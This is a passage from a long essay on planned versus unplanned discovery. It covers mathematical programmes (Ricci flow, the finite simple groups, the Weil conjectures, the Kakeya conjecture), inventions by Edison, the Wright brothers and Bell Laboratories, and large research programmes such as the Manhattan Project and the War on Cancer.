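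Hamilton had identified the obstacles well. *Hamilton-Perelman's Proof of the Poincaré Conjecture and the Geometrization Conjecture* names the main ones as proving his conjecture that rules out collapse and showing that surgeries don't pile up in time. But Hamilton's plan did not include Perelman's entropy. Perelman writes that the first ten sections of his paper are "not immediately related" to Hamilton's programme, and notes that the functional F had already appeared in string theory. He may still have been looking for a way to prevent collapse, which he called the major stumbling block. It is unclear from his paper whether he set out to remove it or found the entropy while studying the flow for its own sake.

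### Sixteen steps to the finite simple groups

Hamilton's programme relied on one person's equation, whereas about a hundred people worked on classifying the finite simple groups. A *group* is, roughly, a complete set of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube. A *simple* group does not break down into smaller groups, much as a prime number does not factor.

In a series of lectures at the University of Chicago in 1972, the American mathematician Daniel Gorenstein set out a sixteen-step programme for finding every finite simple group. The strategy was to suppose that some simple group is missing from the list of known ones and consider the smallest missing group. Its smaller parts must then be built from groups already on the list. Walter Feit and John Thompson had proved in 1963 that, apart from some easily described cases, a finite simple group contains a symmetry that undoes itself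 when repeated. Specialists could study the part of the group that commutes with this symmetry and try to reconstruct the rest. Gorenstein sorted the possible groups by what these parts look like and proposed how to deal with each kind.

The programme moved faster than most specialists had expected, largely because Michael Aschbacher, who was new to the field, proved one major theorem after another. The plan did not include a complete list of the simple groups, and mathematicians were still discovering new ones after 1972, including the Monster, which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Bernd Fischer and Robert Griess predicted the Monster in 1973, and Griess constructed it several years later.

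In the early 1980s Gorenstein announced that the classification was complete, but the proof for *quasithin* groups was unfinished. These are, roughly, the groups too small for the main method in the harder half of the problem. Geoffrey Mason had written a typescript of about 800 pages on them but had not finished it. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a full proof in 2004, 32 years after the lectures, in two volumes totaling more than 1,200 pages.

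This is the closest case here to a long plan that people wrote down and then carried out. It worked partly because the steps were separate enough for different people to take on, and partly because Feit, Thompson and others had already shown that the methods were powerful. The quasithin episode shows that partial results in mathematics are secure only once somebody has written out the proof and others have checked it. With hundreds of papers in the programme, it was easy to count a step as finished because a capable person was working on it.

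### Grothendieck's route to the Weil conjectures

Alexander Grothendieck's plan for proving the last of the Weil conjectures was as deliberate as Gorenstein's, but someone else proved it by a different method. In the 1940s the French mathematician André Weil studied how many solutions an equation has in a finite number system with q elements. For a curve, the count is q + 1 minus the sum of certain complex numbers α. For the elliptic curve above, with q = 7, these numbers are −1 + √−6 and −1 − √−6. They add up to −2, which gives the count of 10, and each has size √(1 + 6) = √7. Weil proved that for any smooth curve every α has size √q, and he conjectured that something similar holds in all dimensions. In the main case for a space of dimension d, the numbers α should have size q^(d/2). Mathematicians call this conjecture the Riemann hypothesis over finite fields.

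According to *Towards a fractal cohomology* (2017), Grothendieck announced that he would rebuild algebraic geometry to prove Weil's conjectures. He took the last part of his plan from Weil's proof for curves, which depends on showing that a certain quantity is never negative. *The Riemann Hypothesis over Finite Fields* (2015) describes how he came to the general principle behind it in 1958. He wrote that he "stumbled" on the statement he needed while trying to see how far a method of Arthur Mattuck and John Tate would go. Serre told him the statement had been known since 1937.

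Grothendieck then stated the *standard conjectures*, which would supply similar facts in every dimension. *Lecture 7*, a set of course notes, explains that they were meant to make the rest of the proof formal. In a January 1967 letter to his colleague Coates, which the Grothendieck Institute transcribed in 2024, Grothendieck explained how to arrange the conjectures and which combinations would imply others. The following year he called proving them, along with one other problem, "the most urgent task in algebraic geometry" (quoted in nLab's *Standard Conjectures on Algebraic Cycles*).

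In 1973 his student Pierre Deligne proved the last Weil conjecture without them. Leaving out technical conditions, the end of his argument is short:

1. Prove a cruder bound, that each α has size at most q^(d/2 + 1/2). Deligne did this partly by adapting a method that Robert Rankin had used on modular forms in 1939.
2. Apply the same bound to the product of k copies of the space. This has dimension kd, and its numbers include αᵏ, so αᵏ has size at most q^(kd/2 + 1/2).
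3. Take the kth root, which shows that α has size at most q^(d/2 + 1/(2k)).
4. Since k can be as large as you like, the size is at most q^(d/2). A symmetry pairs each α with qᵈ/α, which obeys the same limit, so the size must be exactly q^(d/2).

For a surface with q = 7, the crude bound is about 18.5. Using ten copies of the surface lowers the bound to about 7.7, and the true value is 7.

Some of the results that Grothendieck had wanted for his proof then followed from Deligne's. These include a weak form of the first conjecture, according to Ji's *The Standard Conjectures*, and another weak form over finite fields, according to Milne's *Grothendieck's standard conjecture of Lefschetz type* (2020). Milne still treats the strong form as unproved. Grothendieck's reduction was correct, but it replaced a hard problem with one that has turned out to be harder. A reduction guarantees that reaching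 a subgoal is enough, but mathematicians have to judge for themselves whether they can reach it.

The plan partly succeeded. Deligne's proof relied throughout on *étale cohomology*, the theory that produces the numbers α. Grothendieck and his collaborators had developed it for use on these conjectures, as the plan called for, but Deligne used it differently than they had intended.

### A needle in three dimensions

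A recent example began in 1917, when the Japanese mathematician Sōichi Kakeya asked how small an area a needle needs in order to turn right round. Abram Besicovitch later showed that the area can be as small as you like, and that a set containing a needle in every direction can have zero area. The three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture is that such a set in space has dimension 3, even if its volume is zero. In practice this means that if you thicken the needles into tubes of width δ, the volume they fill shrinks extremely slowly as δ shrinks. By comparison, thickening a flat sheet gives a volume proportional to δ.

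Nets Katz and Terence Tao had a strategy for proving this, which Tao described on his blog in 2014, but they had not managed to carry it out. They would suppose that a counterexample exists and show that it must be "sticky", meaning that tubes pointing in nearly the same direction lie close together, at every scale. They would then show that it has so much further structure that it contradicts a theorem about adding and multiplying numbers.

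Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the sticky case in 2022, broadly along these lines. In February 2025 they posted a 127-page proof of the full three-dimensional conjecture. To get beyond the sticky case, they worked on a more general problem, which covers any collection of tubes that does not crowd too many into one convex region, whether or not the tubes point in different directions. The broader statement was more useful because they could apply it again at different scales. Their proof also used the sticky case. Katz and Tao had chosen a good subgoal, but getting from it to the full conjecture required an idea that was not part of their strategy.

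### A route or a list of subgoals

| | Who held the goal? | How many steps ahead? | What changed the plan? | What supplied the decisive step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, 1986–94 | Wiles, later with Taylor | The final reduction, then one or two steps at a time | A better prime, Flach's method and its failure | Recognition that a dropped approach would now work |
| Ricci flow, to 2003 | Hamilton, then Perelman | Four parts with known gaps | A hope that Perelman could not confirm | Derivation, from a new quantity |
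| Finite simple groups, 1972–2004 | A community led by Gorenstein | Sixteen steps | New groups and one unfinished step | Many derivations |
| Weil conjectures, to 1973 | Grothendieck, then Deligne | Two conjectures that would imply the rest | Nobody could prove them | Derivation, with a method from another problem |
| Kakeya, to 2025 | Katz and Tao, then Wang and Zahl | A few stages | The gap between the sticky case and the rest | Derivation, from a broader problem |

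These plans extended much further ahead than those in Krebs's or Faraday's notebooks. But they were mostly lists of statements that would complete the proof if someone proved them, with little about how to prove the hardest ones. Simon's means-ends analysis produces lists like these. The lists helped a great deal, because Wiles knew that his work on elliptic curves would settle Fermat's theorem, and Perelman could find out from Hamilton's papers which missing result was blocking progress.

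Gorenstein's programme is the strongest evidence so far against Lehman and Stanley's view that ambitious goals mislead. The people who wanted the classification early on achieved it by working through a written plan. The programme is less of a problem for Simon's view, since the specialists knew their problem space well. Perelman's entropy and Deligne's use of Rankin fit Lehman and Stanley's view better, since both relied on ideas developed for other purposes, although Perelman and Deligne knew which gap those ideas could fill.

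All but one of these programmes reached their goal by roughly the planned means, so they are surely more successful than long-range programmes in general. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé presented a proof of Fermat's theorem to the Paris Academy that failed because he had assumed that certain numbers factor in only one way. In the 1920s David Hilbert planned to prove the consistency of mathematics by elementary methods, and in 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that nobody could do so in the way Hilbert had hoped. Most failed programmes are less famous than Lamé's and Hilbert's.

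Whether a programme counts as a success also depends on when it is judged. Hamilton said in 2011, according to the Shaw Prize's *Condolence*, that the work had seemed "impossible and foolish" when he began in the mid-1970s. A historian writing in 2001 could have described the Ricci flow as a promising plan that had stalled, which is roughly how the standard conjectures look now. To find out how often such plans work, someone could collect the programmes described in mathematicians' surveys from, say, 1970 and check what became of each. That sample would at least include programmes that nobody finished.

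## Invention by design: Edison, the Wright brothers and the transistor

Wiles knew from Ribet's reduction what he had to prove before anyone knew how to prove it, and inventors can sometimes do something similar. They start from a *specification*, a statement of what the finished device must do, and calculate what one of its parts must be like before anyone can make that part. The inventors of the electric light, the aeroplane and the transistor all knew roughly what device they wanted, but they differed greatly in how much their calculations helped.

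### The price of copper

In September 1878 Thomas Edison, already known for his work on the telegraph and telephone, visited a Connecticut workshop to see a system of electric arc lights. A week later the *New York Sun* published his plan to light lower Manhattan with electricity. According to the Thomas A. Edison Papers' *conceiving the system*, he modelled the plan on the gas industry. Current would run through underground mains to lamps in converted gas fittings, and customers would pay by meter.

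Gas customers could turn each lamp on and off separately, so Edison had to connect his lamps in parallel, each on its own branch between the two main wires. The system also had to be cheap enough to compete with gas, but it needed a lot of copper. The historian Paul Israel writes that the cost of copper had stymied other researchers.

Edison wanted an incandescent lamp, in which a current heats a thin conductor until it glows. The current also heats the mains, wasting I²r watts, where I is the current and r is the resistance of the mains. The lamps receive VI watts, where V is the voltage. Doubling the voltage therefore halves the current needed for the same light, and mains with a quarter of the copper then waste no more power than before. But a lamp of resistance R uses V²/R watts, so it needs four times the resistance to use the same power at twice the voltage.

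Suppose 100 lamps use 100 watts each, and the company will accept losing another 1,000 watts in the mains.

| | Low-resistance lamps | High-resistance lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance of each lamp | 1 ohm | 100 ohms |
| Voltage | 10 volts | 100 volts |
| Current for all 100 lamps | 1,000 amps | 100 amps |
| Resistance of mains that lose 1,000 watts | 0.001 ohm | 0.1 ohm |
| Copper needed, relative to the second column | 100 | 1 |

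Edison's authorized 1910 biography, co-written by one of his lawyers, includes a more extreme comparison by the physicist George Barker. Barker calculated that if the copper for an area cost $100,000 with Edison's lamps, it would cost about $200 million with a lamp another inventor made in 1875.

The burner also needed a small surface, because a larger one takes more power to keep hot. Halving the burner's diameter and doubling its length leaves the surface the same but multiplies the resistance by eight. Edison settled on 110 volts. A higher voltage would have saved more copper but required a burner that was even harder to make.

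The biography presents this as the reasoning he started from, but the order of events is less clear. The Edison Papers date his preference for high resistance in parallel circuits to November 1877, but they don't establish when he saw that it saved copper. In 1878 he had another reason to use parallel circuits, since his early lamps had a regulator that briefly cut each one out of the circuit. His colleague Charles Batchelor certainly understood the cost by November 1878, when he wrote that a competing design would need "enormous large conductors". By January 1879 another assistant, Francis Upton, was calculating the resistance of copper wires and the cost of electric light, according to the editors' notes on the Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Technical Note, January 1879*. So the laboratory knew what kind of burner it needed for most of a year before it had one.

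### Cotton, cardboard and bamboo

Edison could not tell from the calculation what material to use for the burner. He first hoped to use metal, with the regulator interrupting the current before the metal melted, and he designed many regulators based on his telegraph switches. In the spring of 1879 he found that heating a platinum wire while pumping the air out of the bulb drove gases out of the metal. A wire that would have melted in the open air at the brightness of four candles now gave the light of 25. His staff therefore worked on better pumps, and by about October they could reduce the air pressure to a millionth of normal.

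Platinum was too expensive, though, and Edison found no cheap supply when he wrote to mining districts and American ambassadors. The better vacuum allowed him to return to carbon, which had burned up within minutes in his earlier trials. Batchelor spent two weeks trying to form spirals of lampblack, the soot that the laboratory collected for telephone transmitters. Early on 22 October 1879, the staff tried a carbonized cotton thread. The Thomas A. Edison Papers quote Batchelor's record that its resistance was 113 ohms at the start. It burned for thirteen and a half hours before the staff turned up the current, and the bulb cracked an hour later. The biography says the thread lasted more than forty hours, but Batchelor's record is the better evidence.

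By 27 October Batchelor had carbonized twenty materials, including cork, celluloid and fishing line. Cardboard worked well enough for a public exhibition at New Year, but under a microscope its fibres looked like sticks thrown together. Edison told his staff to find a plant with parallel fibres, and the chemist Otto Moses searched the scientific literature. According to the Thomas A. Edison Papers, Moses's survey helped guide the research, which soon concentrated on grasses and canes. Charles Flammer's *Notebook Entry* of July 1880 lists lamp 1260 as bamboo "taken from top of a fan". On 1 December Batchelor ordered that all laboratory lamps use bamboo and have a resistance below 400 ohms.

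According to the biography, Edison carbonized at least 6,000 plant species and tested them in lamps, then and later. If the laboratory numbered its lamps from the beginning, it had made only 1,260 by July 1880, some with paper filaments. So the laboratory must have tested most of the 6,000 after it had chosen bamboo, if the figure is right at all.

Edison used the laws of electricity and the price of copper to work out how much resistance the burner needed, and therefore how thin it had to be. He and his staff found the material by trial and error within the limits set by that calculation, and they used a microscope to learn what sort of fibre to look for. Edison improved the vacuum to save a platinum lamp that he then abandoned, but the better vacuum turned out to be what carbon needed. It is a good example of what Lehman and Stanley call a stepping stone, though Edison found it while pursuing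 the same goal.

When Edison's staff mapped the first district of Manhattan, they found that the copper mains would still cost too much. According to a biographical chapter, *Thomas Alva Edison*, he solved this with a new layout of feeders and mains that cut the cost of the chief conductors by seven-eighths. He signed a patent application for it in August 1880.

### The phonograph

Edison had invented the phonograph, without setting out to, a year before he took up the light. In July 1877 he was working on the telephone, which he thought of as a "speaking telegraph", and on a machine for Western Union that embossed telegraph messages on paper and could replay them. According to the Thomas A. Edison Papers, he combined the two on 18 July, when he spoke into a diaphragm with a point that pressed against moving waxed paper. He saw that his voice had left indentations and wrote that he would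 be able to store and reproduce speech.

Batchelor recalled decades later that Edison made the suggestion at a midnight supper, and that within about an hour they had played back "Mary had a little lamb" as "ary ad elll am". The National Park Service's *Origins of Sound Recording* quotes his account and calls Edison's path to the phonograph indirect. Edison then spent most of the autumn working on the telephone. He gave his machinist a design for a cylinder machine at the end of November, and it worked on the first try.

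Edison had no specification for a talking machine before July. He wanted to record telephone messages so that a clerk could copy them out slowly, and he realized that a telegraph machine could record them.

### Lift, control and power

The Wright brothers, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, came closer than Edison to working through a list of requirements. An aeroplane needs enough lift to overcome its weight and enough thrust to overcome drag, and its pilot needs to control which way it points. George Cayley, an English engineer, had separated lift from propulsion in 1799. Bradshaw and Lienert, in *The Invention of the Airplane*, trace how the Wrights took up one requirement after another:

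1. In 1899 they built a kite with a five-foot wingspan to test Wilbur's idea of controlling roll by twisting the wings. It worked.
2. In 1900 they built a glider, but mostly flew it as a kite without a pilot and with the twisting controls tied off. They measured its pull with a spring balance and found much less lift than they expected.
3. In 1901 they built a second glider with the wing curvature that the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal had used for his published tables of lift, and they brought their own instrument for measuring the wind. The lift was still too low. On the way home Wilbur told Orville that people would not fly for fifty years.
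4. That autumn they built three instruments for measuring lift, two of them wind tunnels. With the last one they measured the lift and drag of fifty wing shapes in three weeks.
5. In 1902 they built a glider with a much more efficient wing and control in all three directions.
6. In the winter of 1902–03 they worked out a theory of propellers, which they tested in the wind tunnel, and in 1903 they built a powered aircraft.

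The 1901 measurements were discouraging but useful. Engineers predicted lift from the formula L = k × S × V² × C, where S is the wing's area, V the speed of the air, C a number from tables such as Lilienthal's and k a constant for the pressure of moving air. The Wrights knew the area and had measured the lift and the wind, so the error had to be in the published numbers or in how they had applied them. One error was in the value of k that engineers had used for more than a century, which was about 50% too high.

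The Wrights developed their propeller theory by treating a propeller as a wing that moves in a circle. If an aircraft flies at 14 metres per second and its propeller turns six times a second, the part of the blade half a metre from the hub moves sideways at about 19 metres per second. It therefore meets the air at an angle of about 37 degrees to the plane in which it turns. At 1.25 metres from the hub, the blade moves at 47 metres per second and the angle is about 17 degrees. The blade therefore has to be twisted along its length, and the Wrights could use what they knew about wings to work out what each section would do.

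### Parts and whole aircraft

Gary Bradshaw, who had worked with Simon on BACON, and Marsha Lienert use Simon's theory to explain why the Wrights progressed so fast. By 1905 the brothers were flying 24 miles. Of 39 craft that others tested before 1906, only four flew more than 300 feet. Bradshaw and Lienert say that these rivals searched a *design space*, building a complete aircraft, trying it and then building another, while the Wrights searched a *function space*. The brothers took one thing an aircraft has to do, found a way to test solutions to it alone, and put the best solution into the next craft.

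Bradshaw and Lienert give two reasons why testing parts separately should be faster than testing whole aircraft. First, if a glider flies only 80 feet, the inventor can't tell whether to blame the wings, the tail or the wind, whereas a wind tunnel shows which wing lifts best. Second, there are fewer possibilities to search. They count 12,960,000 designs from nine features such as the number of wings, the wingspan and the position of the tail. The figure depends on arbitrary choices (it allows up to 80 wings), but the principle is sound. An inventor choosing from 50 wings, 10 propellers and 5 control systems could build 2,500 different aircraft, but would have only 65 parts to test.

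This saving requires the parts to be nearly independent, and in an aircraft they aren't quite. Twisting the wings increases the lift on one side but also the drag, which can swing the aircraft the wrong way. To deal with this, the Wrights had to add a tail rudder in 1902 and then make it movable. They discovered the problem by flying whole gliders. Bradshaw and Lienert overstate the case when they say the 1899 kite had largely solved the control problem.

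Their best example of a rival is Octave Chanute, an engineer who later became the Wrights' friend. In 1896 he built a glider with six pairs of wings that he could move along its body. He tried all six in front, then other arrangements, and finally five in front and one behind. That version flew 82 feet, and 188 feet with another surface above the wings. Chanute could easily vary the wing arrangement, but he could judge each one only by how the whole glider flew. Still, the Wrights took the braced biplane structure of their early craft from him, so his work on complete gliders saved them part of the search.

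Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fits the theory less well. He measured the forces on moving plates with a whirling arm years before the Wrights built their tunnel, and in 1896 his unpiloted steam-powered models flew more than half a mile. Bradshaw and Lienert leave models out of their comparison because their performance is hard to equate with that of larger craft. Langley's full-size machine fell into the Potomac twice in 1903 with its pilot aboard. Lilienthal had also studied lift separately and published tables of his results.

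Other people also tested functions separately, but the Wrights were unusual in doing it for every function, including control, which Langley had neglected. The historian Charles Gibbs-Smith stressed their interest in active control. Bradshaw and Lienert reply, correctly, that this interest can't explain the Wrights' work on lift and propellers. But Langley's failure suggests that working on lift and power separately wasn't enough without active control.

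Bradshaw and Lienert also reject other explanations for the Wrights' success, such as teamwork, lack of money and skill at building light structures, because rivals shared these traits. They admit that this doesn't rule out a combination of traits that only the Wrights had. With only one success to explain, the evidence can't settle how much each factor contributed.

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird objects to the theory itself, arguing in *Flying bicycles* (2005) that the Wrights' use of analogy and their diagnostic reasoning go beyond what current psychological theories and programs can explain. The propeller is evidence for his view, because the brothers designed it by applying a theory of wings. Separate teams working on the wings and the propeller might have missed the connection.

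### The transistor

At the end of the Second World War, telephone networks amplified signals with vacuum tubes, which were bulky and used a lot of power. William Shockley, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, believed he could make an amplifier from a *semiconductor*, a solid such as germanium that conducts electricity less well than a metal. He helped persuade the company to set up a research group on solids. *The Link Between Science and Invention* (Nelson, 1962) reconstructs the group's work from laboratory records, published accounts and conversations with Bell scientists.

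Shockley planned to apply an external electric field to a piece of semiconductor. The field would change the number of electrons free to move, so a small signal could control a much larger current. He calculated that this would work. When the group tried it in 1946 and 1947, the effect was about a thousandth of what he had predicted, and sometimes it was in the wrong direction.

John Bardeen, a theorist in the group, proposed that the electrons were getting trapped at the surface, where they could not carry current. The group began experiments to test this and to find a way around the trapping. In one experiment in late 1947, Bardeen and Walter Brattain put two metal contacts close together on a germanium crystal. Connecting a battery to one contact increased the current through the other, so the device amplified. This was not the effect they were looking for, and the device worked on a different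 principle from Shockley's.

That device was the *point-contact transistor*. To explain it, the group had to think about *minority carriers*. Current in a semiconductor can flow as electrons or as "holes", which are gaps that behave like positive charges. In a crystal where most of the carriers are electrons, the few holes are the minority carriers, and physicists had largely ignored them. The first contact was apparently injecting holes, which flowed across to the second. Once Shockley saw that minority carriers mattered, he designed the *junction transistor*, made from three layers of crystal, entirely on paper. Nelson says that in this case "essentially the theory was the invention". By 1951 Bell could build reliable junction transistors.

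Shockley therefore worked backward from the same goal twice. His first calculation failed because it left out the surface. An accident then showed him what else to include, so his second succeeded. His original idea also worked once engineers learned to control the surface, and nearly all transistors in modern computer chips use an electric field much as he had intended.

Nelson found no sign that anyone at Bell had listed the possible routes to an amplifier and picked the best. He argues that nobody had clearly seen the route to the junction transistor before the experiments, so the experiments did more than make it look promising. The early project reports gave the goal as knowledge of semiconductors and did not mention amplifiers. But Nelson also thinks that much of the work went towards an amplifier because Shockley wanted one, and that people who wanted one were well placed to recognize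 it. He warns that his account is too neat, and he had only this case to generalize from.

### Different pictures of the same goal

The psychologist Michael Gorman and the historian Bernard Carlson studied how Alexander Graham Bell, Edison and Elisha Gray developed the telephone. According to the award abstract on Grantome, they compared the inventors' *mental models* (their pictures of how the device would work) and the strategies they used to develop it. Bell took the human ear as his model, while Edison thought of a telegraph that could speak, so they could want the same device and still try quite different things.

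Gorman and his colleagues also charted, in date order, every sketch by Bell that they could find. Bell often pursued several lines of work at once. Gorman says that calling this a "path" to the telephone makes it sound more linear and goal-directed than it was.

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, applied Campbell's idea of blind variation and selective retention to engineering in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). He thought engineers choose among variations by using substitutes for real use, such as wind tunnels and calculations. In one of his cases, William Durand and Everett Lesley tested propellers at Stanford between 1916 and 1926, systematically varying the blade shape because no theory was good enough to predict the best one.

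Vincenti distinguished *normal design*, in which engineers already know how that kind of device works and what it usually looks like, from *radical design*, in which they don't. This resembles Kuhn's distinction between normal and revolutionary science. In Vincenti's terms, the Wrights' wind tunnel let them eliminate most of the bad wing designs without risking a pilot. Edison's test lamps let him eliminate bad filaments in much the same way.

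### When a specification is enough

| | Who held the goal? | How many steps ahead? | What changed the plan? | What supplied the decisive step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric light, 1878–80 | Edison | The whole system in outline, but the lamp a few trials at a time | The price of platinum and a better vacuum | Derivation, then trial and error |
| Phonograph, 1877 | Nobody before July | One experiment | An idea that came during telephone work | Recognition |
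| Aeroplane, 1899–1903 | The Wrights | Three requirements, usually one at a time | The lift measurements of 1900 and 1901 | An instrument, the wind tunnel |
| Transistor, 1945–51 | Bell Laboratories, and Shockley for the amplifier | One design at a time | A field effect far too small | Accident, then derivation |

Working backward from a specification succeeded when the inventor had a reliable law connecting the performance of the whole device to a property of one of its parts. Edison had a law relating resistance to the amount of copper needed. The Wrights had a lift formula with inaccurate values, which they could correct by measurement. In 1946 Shockley was missing part of the physics, which he could not have found by working backward more carefully.

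An inventor usually can't tell beforehand which of these situations she is in, since Shockley's first calculation must have looked as sound to him as his second. She can find out by testing the calculation before building much on it. The Wrights learned that their lift figures were wrong by flying a glider on a rope and measuring its pull with a spring balance, and Shockley learned from a laboratory experiment that his theory was incomplete. Langley tested his models in the air, but he didn't test whether a pilot could control the full-size machine until he launched it over a river with a man aboard.

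## Planned programmes and targeted research funding

Shockley's first calculation left out part of the physics, and Bell Laboratories discovered this through cheap bench experiments. A government that builds factories or a particle collider based on a calculation risks losing much more. But it can pursue a goal for longer than one scientist's career and fund several approaches at once.

### Fission and the Manhattan Project

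Nobody planned the discovery of nuclear fission, which made the atomic bomb possible. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and believed they had made heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but few people took her seriously. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, analysing the products of similar experiments in Berlin, thought they had found radium, but the substance behaved like barium, whose atoms are little more than half as heavy as uranium's. Their exiled colleague Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split.

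By the spring of 1939 physicists knew that each fission releases more than one neutron, usually two or three, and they could calculate how a chain reaction would grow. If two of those neutrons each split another nucleus, the number of fissions doubles every generation. After 80 doublings, about 2.4 × 10²⁴ nuclei have split, which is roughly a kilogram of uranium. Each generation lasts about a hundredth of a microsecond, so the 80 doublings take less than a microsecond.

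An atomic bomb needed enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 that the neutrons would hit nuclei before escaping. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated that about a pound would be enough. This was far too low, but it helped persuade the British government to take the idea of a bomb seriously, and a bomb was still feasible under better estimates.

From 1942 the US Army ran the Manhattan Project. Its managers did not know which way of producing the material for an atomic bomb would work, so they paid for three methods of separating uranium-235 and for reactors to make plutonium. In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos found that reactor-made plutonium contains an isotope that emits so many neutrons that the planned design, a gun that fired one piece of plutonium into another, would have blown itself apart too early. The laboratory reorganized around a design that squeezed a ball of plutonium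 with explosives, and tested it in July 1945. The goal and the deadline stayed the same, but the managers had to replace a central part of the plan after two years.

### The genome, the Higgs boson and gravitational waves

The Human Genome Project began in 1990, with a plan to read the three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. Biologists already had a method, which Frederick Sanger had published in 1977, but it was too slow and expensive. The planners scheduled years of mapping and development before most of the reading, betting that they could make the method cheaper. They did, and competition from a private company, Celera, sped up the work. The project declared success in 2003, two years early, though about 8% of the genome remained unread until 2022 because the available methods could not read it. Nobody could know in advance what the sequence would show. Many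 biologists had expected about 100,000 genes that code for proteins, but there turned out to be about 20,000.

Physicists searching for the Higgs boson knew from theory the range of energies they needed to search. In 1964, Peter Higgs and others proposed that a field gives some particles their mass. This implied a new particle but not how heavy it was. Physicists later calculated that, without the Higgs or something that does its job, their theory gives probabilities greater than one for certain collisions at energies of about a trillion electronvolts. Exploring those energies would therefore reveal either the Higgs or whatever takes its place. CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and two teams announced the particle's discovery in July 2012. Many of the same physicists also expected the collider to find supersymmetric particles, but they had no comparable guarantee, and no such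 particles had been found by the mid-2020s.

Albert Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, but detecting them required an extremely sensitive instrument. A passing wave stretches one arm of an L-shaped detector and squeezes the other. Even a strong wave changes their length by only about one part in 10²¹, so arms four kilometres long change by 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, about a four-hundredth of the width of a proton. In 1972 the physicist Rainer Weiss listed the main sources of noise in such a detector and estimated their size, so builders knew what they had to suppress. Astronomers then found a pair of neutron stars whose orbit shrinks at the rate Einstein's theory predicts, and few physicists doubted after that that the waves existed. The LIGO detectors ran from 2002 to 2010 and detected no waves. Their planners had always intended to build a more sensitive second version, which recorded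 two black holes merging in September 2015.

### The War on Cancer

In January 1971 President Richard Nixon asked for the kind of concentrated effort against cancer that had split the atom and reached the Moon. He signed the National Cancer Act that December, and some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976. The biologist Sol Spiegelman compared the idea to trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's law of gravity.

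When the National Cancer Institute invested heavily in the search for viruses that cause human cancers, nobody knew what made a cell cancerous, whether cancer was one problem or hundreds, or how to tell whether a cure was getting closer. The search found few such viruses. But in 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues reported that the cancer gene in a chicken virus came from a gene in normal chickens. Biologists came to see many cancers as the result of damage to genes that healthy cells need, which eventually gave drug designers specific targets. Searching for human cancer viruses was a poor way to find a cure by 1976, but studying viruses helped biologists learn what cancer is.

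The age-adjusted US death rate from cancer rose until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third. Much of the fall came from people smoking less, and earlier detection and better treatment also contributed. It is hard to say how much of the decline resulted from funding under the National Cancer Act of 1971, because nobody can observe the same decades without that funding.

### What the planners had to know

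At the start, the planners of the successful programmes all had good reason to think that their target existed within reach, and they could calculate roughly how large, cheap or sensitive their equipment had to be. They did not need to know how to build it. Edison and the Wrights worked from the same kind of specification on a smaller scale, but nobody could have written one for a cure for cancer in 1971.

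| | Who held the goal? | How many steps ahead? | What changed the plan? | What supplied the decisive step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | The US government | Several parallel routes in outline | Stray neutrons from plutonium | An unplanned discovery in 1938, then derivation |
| Human genome, 1990–2003 | Public funders | Fifteen years, in stages | Better machines and a private rival | Instruments |
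| Higgs boson, 1964–2012 | Particle physicists, then CERN | From theory to collider, over decades | Delays, but not the target | Derivation, then an instrument |
| Gravitational waves, 1972–2015 | A few physicists, then a US funder | Two generations of detector | Very little | An instrument |
| War on Cancer, from 1971 | Congress and the National Cancer Institute | No route to a cure | Few human cancer viruses | No single step |

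Those two kinds of knowledge aren't always enough. Physicists have known since the 1950s which nuclei to fuse in a power station and at what temperature, but the hot gas leaked out of their magnetic traps much faster than they expected, and there is still no commercial fusion power. The cases discussed here are also famous and have known outcomes, so it is easy to find a rule that fits them.

### Two studies that worked backward

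In the 1960s two American agencies tried to measure how much planned research contributes to technology, and came to opposite conclusions. The Defense Department went first. Its teams examined 20 weapons and pieces of military equipment, including missiles, a howitzer and a night-vision scope, in four steps:

1. Compare the system with the one it replaced, and list the parts that depended on newer science or technology.
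2. Ask the engineers who used each new idea where they got it, then ask that source, and so on back to the originator.
3. Record each "event" on the way, meaning a new idea and the work that first tested it.
4. Note who did the work, who paid and what they wanted.

The final report, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), covers 710 events. In 61% of them, the objective was to meet a specific system's requirements, and more than 85% of the technological events came after a group working on an application had defined the problem. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who ran the project, wrote in *Science* in 1967 that only 0.3% of the events came from undirected science.

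The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's undirected science, commissioned a reply from the IIT Research Institute. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced the history of five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a chemical technique. It classed about 70% of the critical events behind them as "non-mission" research, done for knowledge rather than for an application, and found that all five innovations originated in such research.

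The different time windows explain much of the disagreement. Hindsight's teams looked back only about 20 years, to 1945. The TRACES researchers set no cutoff, and began their history of ferrites with crystal chemistry in 1895. By their count, 70% of the non-mission events had already happened 20 years before the innovation, but only 38% of the mission-oriented ones had.

We estimate that a 20-year window would have cut the non-mission share of TRACES events from 70% to somewhere between 41% and 53%. Of every 100 events, 70 were non-mission, and the window would remove 49 of those and leave 21. The other 30 were mission-oriented research or development. At most about 11 of them would be removed, assuming that development work came no earlier than mission-oriented research, so between 19 and 30 would remain.

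That is a big drop, but the two studies are still far apart. Hindsight's teams also counted only what was new since the previous weapon, so they left out anything both generations relied on, however important, such as Newton's laws. The report concedes that people who wanted a better amplifier but knew no wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor. The TRACES researchers looked only at civilian innovations, and each team decided for itself which events were non-mission.

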